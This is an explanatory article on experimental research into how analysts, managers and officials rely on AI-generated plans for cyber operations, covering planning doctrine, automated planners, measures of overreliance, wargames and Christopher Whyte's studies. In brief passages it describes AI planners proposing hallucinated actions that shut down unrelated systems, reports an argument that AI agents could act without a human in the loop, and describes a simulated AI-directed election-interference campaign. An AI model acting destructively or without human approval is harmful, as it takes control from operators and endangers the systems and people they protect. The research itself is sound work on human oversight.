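# How decision-makers respond to AI-generated plans for cyber operations: the experimental evidence

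## What is an AI-generated cyber plan, and who decides on it?

A cyber operation is an action in or through computer networks to defend one's own systems or affect an opponent's. Examples include a company shutting an intruder out of its servers and a military unit disrupting an enemy's communications. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020), the alliance's current text according to Vasilescu (2026), divides military cyber operations into defensive ones, which preserve the freedom to use cyberspace, and offensive ones, which project power to achieve military objectives.

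A course of action is a complete option for reaching an objective, which planners set out so that a decision-maker can compare it with others. An AI-generated plan is a course of action, or a recommendation to take one, that an AI system produces for a person to accept, change or reject. Software that analyses a situation and advises the person who makes the decision is called a decision support system. That person can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and researchers have begun to run experiments on when each happens.

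Suppose that at two in the morning, a hospital's monitoring software flags an intruder using an administrator's account. An AI tool recommends cutting the hospital's network off from the outside world immediately. The alternative is to watch the intruder for another day to learn how they got in and which machines they control. Cutting the network off stops the intruder's commands, but also referrals, outside laboratory results and messages from ambulances. If the intruder has a second way in that nobody has found, they can return when the hospital reconnects.

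### From objective to review

Military staffs plan in a fixed order, and a hospital's security team goes through a compressed version of it.

| Step | In the hospital | What an AI tool can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep patients safe, remove the intruder | Very little; people set the goal, sometimes as numbers |
| Picture of the network | Which machines has the intruder reached? | Summaries of logs and alerts, matched to known attacks |
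| Options | Cut off now, watch for a day, isolate a few machines | A list of candidate actions |
| Comparison | Lost services against the risk of a wider attack | Predicted outcomes and recovery times |
| Approval | Someone with authority says yes or no | A recommendation with reasons |
| Execution | Staff close the connections | Instructions or, if people allow it, the action itself |
| Review | Is the intruder out? | An estimate of whether the attack has stopped |

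NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) requires staff to test every option before the commander sees it. They check whether the option is feasible with the time and resources available, whether its likely benefits outweigh its drawbacks, whether it is complete, whether it differs enough from the other options, and whether it accomplishes the mission. Staff must adjust or drop an option that fails any test. The requirement that options differ is important for AI advice because a tool that delivers a single recommendation gives the decision-maker nothing to compare it with. However, NATO lets a commander order a single option when the situation demands immediate action, which may well be the case for the hospital at two in the morning.

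At the approval step, the commander can accept an option in full, accept it with changes, merge several options, or order a new one. In the hospital, a merged option might disconnect the office computers but keep the laboratory link open while the team monitors it. Software with a single "approve" button makes it harder to merge options this way.

Offensive planning follows the same order. The Dutch military academics Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), list tools that rank targets, simulate several courses of action and map how civilian and military systems depend on each other. They also observe that people generally stay involved during planning, but that human oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring. If so, approving the plan may be the last point at which a person has much influence.

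### Two kinds of planning tool

The older kind of tool calculates which action to take. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) treats defence as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions in sequence without seeing the true state of things. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state of the network, updates those probabilities as sensor reports arrive, and picks the action with the best expected result over the steps ahead. The paper's smallest example has four machines, each either compromised or clean, which makes sixteen states. The defender earns 10 points for every step without a compromised target and loses 800 if the attacker reaches one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one of the two intermediate machines and 50 for resetting everything. The best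 strategy for even a simplified problem of this sort can have more than 100,000 decision points, too many for an analyst to work out by hand.

A one-step version of the hospital's choice shows the mechanism, with invented numbers. Say the planner starts with a probability of 0.2 that the intruder has reached the patient records. Then an alert arrives, of a type that sensors raise 70% of the time when an intruder is there and 10% of the time when none is. By Bayes' rule the probability becomes

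$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.64.$$

Cutting the network off costs 40 points either way. Waiting costs 100 points if the intruder is at the records, because they will lock them within the day, and 5 points if not. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 24 points before the alert and about 65 after it, so the recommendation flips from "watch" to "cut off". (A full planner would also consider waiting six hours and then deciding again.)

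The recommendation depends as much on the penalties as on the probability. If the hospital had set the penalty for a disconnection at 70 points instead of 40, the same planner would still recommend watching after the same alert. People have to set these penalties, and Booker and Musman describe the values in their own example as somewhat arbitrary.

Researchers still build planners like this. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) applies the same framework to operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The weak point of these planners is that they need a simulator. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu point out in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) that accurate simulators are rare, and that a standard one covers only about 20 attacker actions and countermeasures.

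Their alternative is the newer kind, in which a language model reads the evidence and writes the plan in prose. They trained a model on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. It takes in logs and alerts, adds current information about threats, drafts several candidate actions, predicts the results of each, and recommends the one with the shortest expected recovery time. The action can be anything that can be written as text, from a single command to a long procedure. IBM and Google already sell security services that run on language models.

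A plan written in prose can cover situations that no one has simulated, but it reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) counts an action as hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected time to finish the job, such as repairing a flaw that does not exist or shutting down a system unrelated to the incident. In the hospital, that could be a confidently worded instruction to disconnect a scanner the intruder never touched.

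Their safeguard is to ask the model for $N$ candidate actions, have it predict the time $T_i$ remaining after each, and score how well the predictions agree:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar{T})^2\right)$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average prediction and $\beta$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. With $\beta = 0.01$, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 hours score 0.99, while 4, 12 and 32 hours score 0.25. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, the tool withholds its advice and seeks a test on a replica of the network or an expert's view. The score measures only how closely the predictions agree, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass. The researchers prove that the right threshold can cap the share of hallucinated actions that get through if new incidents resemble the ones used to set it. An attacker with a new method could break that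 condition.

The two kinds are now merging. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a language-model agent but frames its task as a partially observable decision process, and *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes an agentic planner that acts on current probabilities about the network. The first system and the one in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) both minimise the total time their actions take. A cancelled operation at the hospital would not count towards that total unless someone added it. Designers can add constraints, such as keeping certain services available, but a person who reads only the finished recommendation may not know whether they did.

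### Who decides, and what each can check

The operator is the analyst on shift in the security operations centre, the team that watches the hospital's networks and handles suspected intrusions. She decides whether the evidence supports the recommendation and whether to pass it to someone more senior. She may have authority to isolate one computer, though probably not the whole hospital. She can open the logs, see whether the suspicious login came from a contractor doing maintenance, and confirm that the machines in the plan exist. In the worked example, she can challenge the 0.64, but she is badly placed to judge how a disconnection would affect patients.

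The manager, perhaps the hospital's duty director, decides whether to cut the network off. He can challenge the 40 points by phoning the wards to ask how long they can work on paper, and he can ask for a third option. But he has to take the probability largely from the analyst or the tool.

A policymaker decides whether to treat the intrusion as a national matter, warn other hospitals, send government help or act against whoever is responsible. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security leads the protection of critical infrastructure, and military cyber teams may step in after a major attack on it only when directed. The military may conduct offensive cyber operations to defend the country when the president directs it, although classified guidance from 2018 reportedly gives the head of US Cyber Command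 more authority. The policymaker can check legal powers, intelligence reports and whether other hospitals have seen the same intruder, but she gets the technical evidence third-hand. She may also have reason to prefer watching the intruder for a day, since that could reveal who the intruder works for, while the hospital bears the risk of waiting.

### Why cyber plans are hard to judge

Much of what a cyber operation achieves is invisible. NATO notes that the effects can seem intangible to anyone not directly involved, which makes their military value hard to quantify. When a disconnection at the hospital succeeds, the staff see no attack and a lot of inconvenience. Nobody can be certain whether the intruder would have struck, so the staff learn little about whether the tool was right.

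The intruder's identity is uncertain too. NATO warns of operations through proxies and under false flags, and expects many incidents to remain deniable and some untraceable. Identity matters to the hospital's choice because a criminal who wants a ransom may lock the records tonight, while a spy may prefer to stay quiet for months.

Side effects spread through connections that no one has fully mapped. The hospital's link, for example, may also carry a neighbouring clinic's appointments. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that defenders have a partial, noisy and often delayed view of their own networks, and that a wrong defensive action can disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for the attacker.

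Human approval also takes time. Hammar and colleagues note that in a ransomware attack, where criminals encrypt files and demand payment, a delay of a few minutes may let the malware spread. Booker and Musman conclude that some attacks will move too fast for a person to approve each response. One of their suggestions is to let automated responses limit the damage while analysts assess the situation. The hospital could trust the tool to cut the link for the first hour without approval, and have people decide about the rest of the day.

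### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a source of advice is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by asking the person. Reliance is acting on the advice. The two can differ. An analyst relies on a tool without much trust if she tells a colleague that she doubts it, then approves its plan because the hour is late and the manager wants an answer.

Overreliance means following wrong advice, as when the analyst never checks a login that really was the contractor's and the hospital needlessly loses a day of normal service. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the manager dismisses the warning and the records are locked by noon. Sound advice under uncertainty sometimes turns out badly, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove either error. Experiments therefore need a way to establish in advance which advice is correct.

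Each error has a familiar cause. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output without enough checking. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl describes it as well documented and especially likely under pressure. She adds that decision-makers are likely to miss errors when the output matches what they already thought, so an analyst who suspected an intruder all along would be the least likely to look for a contractor. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. A manager shows it if they would accept "cut it off now" from a senior analyst but refuse the same advice when the screen attributes it to an AI. This attribution is a provenance label, which experimenters can change without changing the advice.

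Ideally, the analyst's trust is calibrated, rising and falling with the reliability of the source. If the tool has a good record on stolen passwords and a poor one on medical devices, the analyst should act quickly on the first and check the second. Booker and Musman, drawing on earlier research on automation, name three bases for such trust: the designers' purpose, the process by which the system reaches its output, and its demonstrated performance. The hospital's staff may know the purpose, but they will struggle to follow the process if the system is a large neural network, and they will have little record of its performance on rare events such as serious intrusions.

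### What armed forces said in 2026

In 2026, US military officials said that people would keep making the decisions. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, told Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but would never release a tool without a human in the loop. (A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can stop, what a system proposes.) Asked about harm to civilian infrastructure, Novotny said that existing military rules already cover sites such as hospitals and schools, and that the command tests whether a model follows its instructions. In October, MeriTalk reported a stricter position from Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser to the Department of the Air Force. She said that AI can present the information, but "the human must always make a decision". Jones-Heath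 also worried that operators would lose their skills if AI did all the work, which would leave them less able to catch its mistakes.

Under NATO's planning doctrine, issued in June, the commander chooses a course of action based on the staff's recommendations and personal "estimate, experience and judgement". Under an annex on future planning, staff should consider where and how far to use AI to support decisions.

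These positions settle who decides, but not how much checking a decision requires. The analyst who approves the hospital's disconnection without reading the logs would satisfy all of them. In September, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's Cyber Institute but write in their own name, argue that AI agents can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a person in the loop, and may reduce the errors that people make under stress.

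## How can an experiment tell trust from overreliance?

One analyst may approve a plan after checking the logs, and another may approve it without looking. Both give the same answer, so researchers can tell them apart only if some of the plans should be rejected.

Suppose specialists have checked 200 plans for responding to intrusions and found 140 sound and 60 flawed. Two groups of analysts then decide on all 200.

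| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted, of 140 | 119 | 112 |
| Flawed plans accepted, of 60 | 30 | 37 |
| All plans accepted | 149 (74.5%) | 149 (74.5%) |
| Overreliance | 50% | 62% |
| Underreliance | 15% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 149 | 135 |

The two error rates, where the bar means "given that", are

$$\text{overreliance} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{plan flawed}), \qquad \text{underreliance} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{plan sound}).$$

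Group A correctly accepted 119 sound plans and rejected 30 flawed ones, for a total of 149 correct decisions (coincidentally also the number of plans it accepted). Group B accepted plans at the same rate but made only 135 correct decisions, accepting 112 sound plans and rejecting 23 flawed ones. Approving every plan unread would have given 140 correct decisions, so group B's checking did more harm than good.

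In principle the gap could be far wider. A group that accepts 149 of these plans could make anywhere from 89 to 191 correct decisions, depending on which ones it accepts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example, in which people who follow an AI two-thirds of the time, when the AI is right two-thirds of the time, may be right in anywhere from a third of cases to all of them.

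If the 60 flawed plans were removed, overreliance could not occur, and the analyst who approves everything would get a perfect score. A study in which the advice is always right therefore cannot detect overreliance, however many people take part. Likewise, a study in which the advice is always wrong cannot detect underreliance, because it cannot distinguish habitual refusal from good judgment.

Researchers need to measure both overreliance and underreliance because a change that lowers one can raise the other. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Yet *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and found that 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

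### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that the acceptance rate mixes together. One is discrimination, the ability to tell sound plans from flawed ones. The other is bias, the general readiness to accept. If $H$ is the share of sound plans accepted and $F$ the share of flawed plans accepted, then

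$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a leaning towards acceptance. Group A has a $d'$ of about 1.04 and group B about 0.54, while their values of $c$ are close (−0.52 and −0.57). The groups are about equally willing to say yes, but A is nearly twice as good at choosing when.

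In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. So people responded to the quality of the advice, but only weakly, and they were reluctant to change their minds. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, that reluctance made them less accurate. These results are a reason not to assume that overreliance is always a larger problem than underreliance.

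Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants were about equally accurate with different designs of AI support, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before accepting, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

Plans are harder to score than diagnoses. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures of reliance come from tasks with a fixed right answer, but the output of generative AI often can't be checked against one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that a language model's answer can be partly correct. An experimenter can plant a flaw in an otherwise sound plan or ask a panel of experts to grade plans, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and experts may disagree.

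People can also accept part of a plan, as with the hospital's merged option, and a yes-or-no score doesn't record this. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) varied the quality of AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants shifted towards the exact treatment the AI recommended about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good. But they chose neighbouring treatments selectively, depending on the quality of the advice, and this helped preserve the quality of their decisions.

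### What people say and what they do

Trust questionnaires are easy to administer and predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated at $r = 0.425$ with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Trust scores therefore accounted for about 18% ($r^2$) of the variation in following advice.

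Much of the remaining reliance may have little to do with belief in the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also follow advice to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it, partly because it had social advantages over a human expert.

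Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, observed a gap between how reliable people rated an AI adviser and how often they followed it. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with the adviser and learned the correct answer after each one. For one group, the adviser was wrong on all the first four questions. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet on the fifth question they switched to its answer 61% of the time.

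Only part of that figure is overreliance, because the researchers had the adviser argue for the correct answer in about half of the final conversations. For each student, they had also picked a question the student was unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In a later experiment, they chose a question that the student had answered correctly and with confidence, and had the adviser argue for the wrong answer. An adviser with a bad record persuaded students 21% of the time. People who already know the answer are evidently harder to mislead, but an analyst facing an unfamiliar intrusion may not have that advantage.

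Some studies use "reliance" to describe what participants say they would do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. This stated willingness is closer to trust than to an observed decision.

### Identical advice, different labels

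The simplest design changes only the provenance label. One group reads a plan attributed to a human analyst, and another reads the same plan attributed to an AI. If the researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference in acceptance that is too large for chance must come from the label:

$$\text{label effect} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{AI label}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{human label}).$$

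If 60 of 100 managers accept the plan "cut the network off now" from an AI and 70 of 100 accept it from a senior analyst, the effect of the AI label is −10 percentage points. That suggests algorithm aversion, but it doesn't show that the managers erred. If the plan would disconnect the wrong machines, the AI label improved their decisions. To determine whether the label helps or harms decisions, researchers have to vary the quality of the plan as well as its label, and calculate the effect separately for sound and flawed plans.

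Labels can also lead readers to assume that an AI is fast but untested, or that an analyst has seen similar cases. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment on identifying aircraft, addressed this by describing the human analyst and the algorithm in the same words, either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. It measured trust in AI separately, with a set of questions. The matched wording helps, although "extensively tested" may mean something different when applied to a person.

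### Decide, receive advice, decide again

A second design records what people think before the advice arrives. Psychologists call it a judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a version of it. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the person moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

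Suppose a manager thinks a hospital will need 40 hours to recover, the AI predicts 80, and the manager settles on 60. The weight of advice, which measures how far the manager moved toward the AI's prediction, is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The formula does not work if the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants adopted the advice and the others ignored it. The measure also doesn't show whether the advice was good. If recovery actually takes 45 hours, following the advice increased the manager's error from 5 hours to 15.

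For yes-or-no decisions, researchers learn about reliance mainly from cases where the AI and the human disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. If an analyst had already decided to disconnect the network and the AI then agrees, her approval is almost no evidence of its influence. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports a pilot with ten students, none of whom changed an answer that the advice confirmed. In the main experiment, participants saw advice only when it contradicted them. This saved effort, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement, whereas a planning tool also gives advice that agrees with its user.

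Published overreliance rates can differ even when people behave the same way, because researchers divide by different totals. In the 200-plan example, overreliance is a share of all flawed plans. Raees and Papangelis instead count the times people changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing advice, and divide by all initial disagreements.

Another drawback of the design is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it, which could explain some of the reluctance in Berger and colleagues' data. A security tool often shows its recommendation before the analyst has formed a view, so an experiment that asks for her view first may understate how much she would rely on the tool at work.

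### Conjoint surveys

A conjoint survey varies many features of a system at once. An official might read about two planning tools that differ in their accuracy, their speed, whether they explain themselves and who can stop them, then say which one they would approve. Seven features with two versions each would give 128 possible tools, but no official has to read about all of them, because a computer combines the features at random. Researchers estimate the average effect of a feature, such as a human veto, by comparing officials' answers for all the descriptions that include it with their answers for all those that don't.

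*The Prompt War* (2025) applies the same method to AI models instead of people. Each model reads versions of a text about a possible military intervention that vary in seven ways, including whether domestic support is 65% or 25%. According to the paper, a wargame can't replace this method because nobody can run one often enough to separate the effects of so many factors.

Conjoint surveys suit questions about policy, such as which safeguards would make officials willing to buy a tool. They reveal little about overreliance, because participants choose between descriptions of tools and usually have no wrong plan to catch. An average effect can also hide opposite reactions, for instance if a human veto reassures policymakers but annoys operators. Because the survey combines features at random, it sometimes describes implausible tools.

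### Wargames with a manipulated condition

In a wargame, people act out decisions in a simulated crisis, often in groups. It becomes an experiment when the organisers change one element for some groups and keep everything else the same. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) did this with 580 players in 115 teams. The study was about cyber weapons, not AI advice, but it shows what the method can do.

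Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. An equally strong neighbour had taken control of a disputed region. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system through its computers. Others had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour could do the same to them. A third group had both, and a control group had neither. The briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, as very likely to work but for an unknown length of time.

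Teams wrote a response plan and chose from 16 possible actions. They then did the same for a more severe crisis, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Players also answered individual surveys about their reasons. The two rounds took about three hours.

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one, 21% of teams with only the exploit used them, compared with 11% of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability, and none of the teams without an exploit. Many players who had only the vulnerability said it made them more cautious. The researchers were testing whether fear of a cyber weakness pushes states to strike first, and they concluded that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapon was the greater danger.

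Because the exploit was assigned at random, there is good evidence that it changed what teams did. The evidence that it made them overconfident is weaker. The briefing had told players that the exploit would probably work, and nobody played the neighbour or ruled on what happened next, so the game could not show that using it was a mistake. A study of AI advice that includes no flawed plans has the same gap. In the severe crisis, a little over 30% of the teams assigned no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

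Members of a team decide together, so the number of players overstates the sample size. For nuclear use, the sample is at most 115 teams. If they were divided evenly, each condition had fewer than 30 teams, and 21% of a condition is about six. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 10% to 40%.

Wargames hold people's attention. Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with a survey that used the same material, and 97.5% of the players answered comprehension questions correctly, against 73% of the survey respondents. Participants who haven't noticed what makes their condition different can't react to it, so inattention can make a real effect look small.

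To test AI advice this way, organisers could give every team the same operations plan, label some copies as the work of an AI and others as the work of a staff officer, and plant a flaw in half the copies. The teams' discussions might then show whether anyone looked for the flaw and what happened when someone found it.

### What might not carry over to real decisions

Most participants in this research are not officials. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined a meta-analysis of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded significantly differently to the experimental treatment in only 19 of 162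 comparisons, and the result held in many of the replicators' checks. However, small samples of elites make real differences hard to detect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison for military AI, between 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public.

Students are probably adequate stand-ins for decision-makers when an experiment measures a label effect, but poor ones when it measures overreliance on technical plans, because a student can't notice that a plan relies on a connection the network doesn't have. Flaws in a cyber plan are often in the details of how it uses cyber capabilities. Schneider reports in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'* that cyber experts in her wargames were more precise about those details than other players, though they handled crises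 in much the same way.

The stakes are lower in an experiment than in a real emergency, because approving a bad plan harms no hospital and puts nobody's job at risk. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely when a correct answer is worth much more to them, so laboratory studies may overstate overreliance. But real emergencies also bring fatigue and time pressure, which could increase it. Paying participants for correct answers raises the stakes a little.

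**Small samples.** The overreliance rate was 50% in group A and 62% in group B, a difference of seven plans when each group saw 60 flawed ones. A gap of that size could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 280 decisions on flawed plans in each group, and more if each person makes several. Studies of working cyber specialists rarely have that many, so a finding of "no significant difference" from a few dozen people is weak evidence that no difference exists.

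Most experiments last less than an hour, but an analyst may use the same tool every night for a year. Jones and colleagues found that students came to rely less on a bad adviser over repeated questions if they learned the right answer after each one. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (89% and 90%). Since cyber operators seldom learn whether a plan was right, long experience with a tool may not teach them when to doubt it.

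Seven of the 22 reviewed experiments simulated the AI, and survey experiments often just describe one. This lets researchers control the AI's errors, but participants don't get fluent explanations or the chance to ask questions. Jones and colleagues compared a conversation with an AI to a message that only stated the answer. When the AI argued for a wrong answer, the conversation persuaded people 42% of the time and the message 17%. An experiment that gives participants one line labelled "AI recommendation" may therefore underestimate how often a real assistant would persuade them to accept a bad plan.

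## How do security officials react when AI enters a cyber conflict decision?

Christopher Whyte, an associate professor of homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, has run a series of experiments that place AI in a simulated cyber conflict and record what people decide. Participants in the later experiments work in homeland security, emergency management, the armed forces and policy, whereas most research on reliance on AI uses lay people or crowd workers. These later experiments vary the AI's role in the crisis, from none to running things on its own, which is a bigger change than changing the label that says where a plan came from.

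### Expertise and the human in the loop

The earliest study is Whyte's *Machine Expertise in the Loop* (2022), a peer-reviewed chapter in the proceedings of the *14th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, held by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It examines different forms of AI-built intelligence and how they enter decisions about cyber conflict. The subtitle calls them "decision-making inputs", which suggests that the AI informs a decision that a person makes.

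*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reported two experiments on the same theme. The descriptions of this article and the 2022 chapter are nearly the same, so the article probably grew out of the chapter, and the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

Whyte studied how elite decision-makers perceive an AI's analyses, data collection and decisions. Technical expertise made participants better at judging how useful and credible an input was, which Whyte takes as a sign that training can overcome bias. But when participants perceived a human in the loop, even alongside AI inputs, expertise helped less and they became willing to act on less information.

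An example with invented numbers shows what it means for the benefit to weaken. Suppose participants sort AI-written intelligence reports into reliable and unreliable ones, and get these shares right:

| | No person involved | A person involved |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 75% | 65% |
| Everyone else | 55% | 60% |
| Benefit of expertise | 20 points | 5 points |

The benefit of expertise is 15 points smaller when a person is involved, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

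The benefit of expertise may shrink because experts stop using what they know or because everyone else improves. Only the first explanation would be alarming, and Whyte's other finding, that people were content with less information, suggests it, since they would have less to check the advice against.

At the hospital, the analyst on shift may know that the planning tool handles medical devices poorly. If its plan arrives with a note that a colleague on the day team has reviewed it, she may assume the colleague allowed for this weakness. She then approves disconnecting a scanner without opening the logs, although she was best able to spot the mistake.

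However, acting on less information is sometimes reasonable. In the earlier example of 200 plans, 140 are sound and 60 are flawed. If a reviewer passes every sound plan and stops half of the flawed ones, 170 plans reach the manager and 82% of them are sound, up from 70% without a review, so the manager can reasonably ask fewer questions. If the reviewer approves every plan without reading it, the share stays at 70%, but the manager sees the same signature as after a real review.

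This matters for policies such as US Cyber Command's promise never to release a tool without a human in the loop. If officers higher up check a plan less because a human was involved, a plan that got a careless review could end up less examined than one known to come straight from a machine. Whyte calls the finding worrying because effective human oversight of AI in national security is hard to build.

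The strength of this finding depends on why participants thought a human was involved. If Whyte randomly chose which participants to tell that a person was involved, the comparison is fair. If participants formed the impression themselves, those who assumed a human was present may already have been more trusting, and telling other people about a reviewer might not change how they behave. The result on expertise has a similar weakness under either design, because researchers can't assign technical expertise at random. Experts may also differ from other participants in rank, age or the kind of decisions they make at work.

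### An AI behind the attack

In Whyte's next study, AI influenced the crisis itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) is a research note on how professionals in homeland security and emergency management respond to different degrees of AI agency. It appears to draw on a simulation that the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, describes in more detail.

In that simulation, a foreign government was interfering in an election in the participant's own country. Each participant faced one of three versions of the threat. In the control version, all the hackers were human. In the "tactical" version, AI assisted human hackers. In the "strategic" version, participants learned that an AI program was directing the whole campaign.

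Participants who faced the strategic AI tended to doubt their training and hesitate, and they were more likely to ask for more intelligence. Those in the other two groups generally followed their training. The research note similarly describes people as wary of overstepping and reluctant to be assertive when they saw AI shaping key developments. They showed no such reluctance when AI was absent or served as a limited aid to human analysis.

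The two descriptions differ on who took part. The research note describes the participants as national security decision-makers "from across the United States", while the Wilder School counts almost 700 professionals in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia. Both could be right if the research note covers only the American participants, but neither description mentions a subset, so the size and nationality of the note's sample are unclear. This matters because results from four countries with different emergency systems and experience of election interference would be better evidence of a general reaction than results from one.

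The Wilder School reports the direction of the effects but not their size. The sample size allows a rough estimate of the smallest difference that would be statistically significant. If Whyte divided 700 people evenly, each version had about 233. If half of those facing human hackers asked for more intelligence, the share among those facing the strategic AI would have to differ by at least about 9 percentage points to be significant. So if the Wilder School is describing a significant difference in a yes-or-no choice like this, the difference was probably not tiny. The minimum would be higher if the analysis included only the American participants.

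It is harder to say whether the hesitation was a mistake. National security organisations train people to hesitate less under uncertainty, and by that standard these participants did badly. But asking for more intelligence may be good judgment when officials face an opponent unlike any they have faced before. We can't call it an error without knowing the best response to an AI-run election campaign, and officials have little experience to draw on.

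#### The rash minority

Most participants thought that AI could boost human abilities. A small group believed that it could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general. Unlike their colleagues, these participants responded to the strategic AI by accepting risks, pressing ahead and making decisions that contradicted their training. According to the research note, the restraining effect of AI disappeared among people with this belief, and their education did less to steer them towards prudent choices.

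Whyte calls the underlying attitude the "Great Machine" problem, after the discredited theory that great men drive history. People with this attitude have misplaced faith in the power of a single technology. Whyte's example is radio waves, which inspired attempts to build death rays before scientists put them to practical use in radar.

This finding deserves more caution than the one about hesitation. If the small group was a tenth of the sample, it had about 70 people, or 23 in each version of the threat. An experiment with groups that small has a good chance of detecting only differences of around 40 percentage points or more. If a smaller difference does reach statistical significance, the experiment will tend to overestimate it.

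The belief that AI will replace whole professions was not randomly assigned either, and people who hold it may take more risks in general. Comparing them with people who held the same belief but faced human hackers would help rule this out. If both groups were equally bold, the AI did not cause the boldness. The research note's claim that the restraining effect disappeared implies such a comparison, which is more informative than knowing only that believers acted rashly. The timing of Whyte's question about the belief also matters, because an hour spent confronting an all-powerful AI could change what someone thinks about the future of their job.

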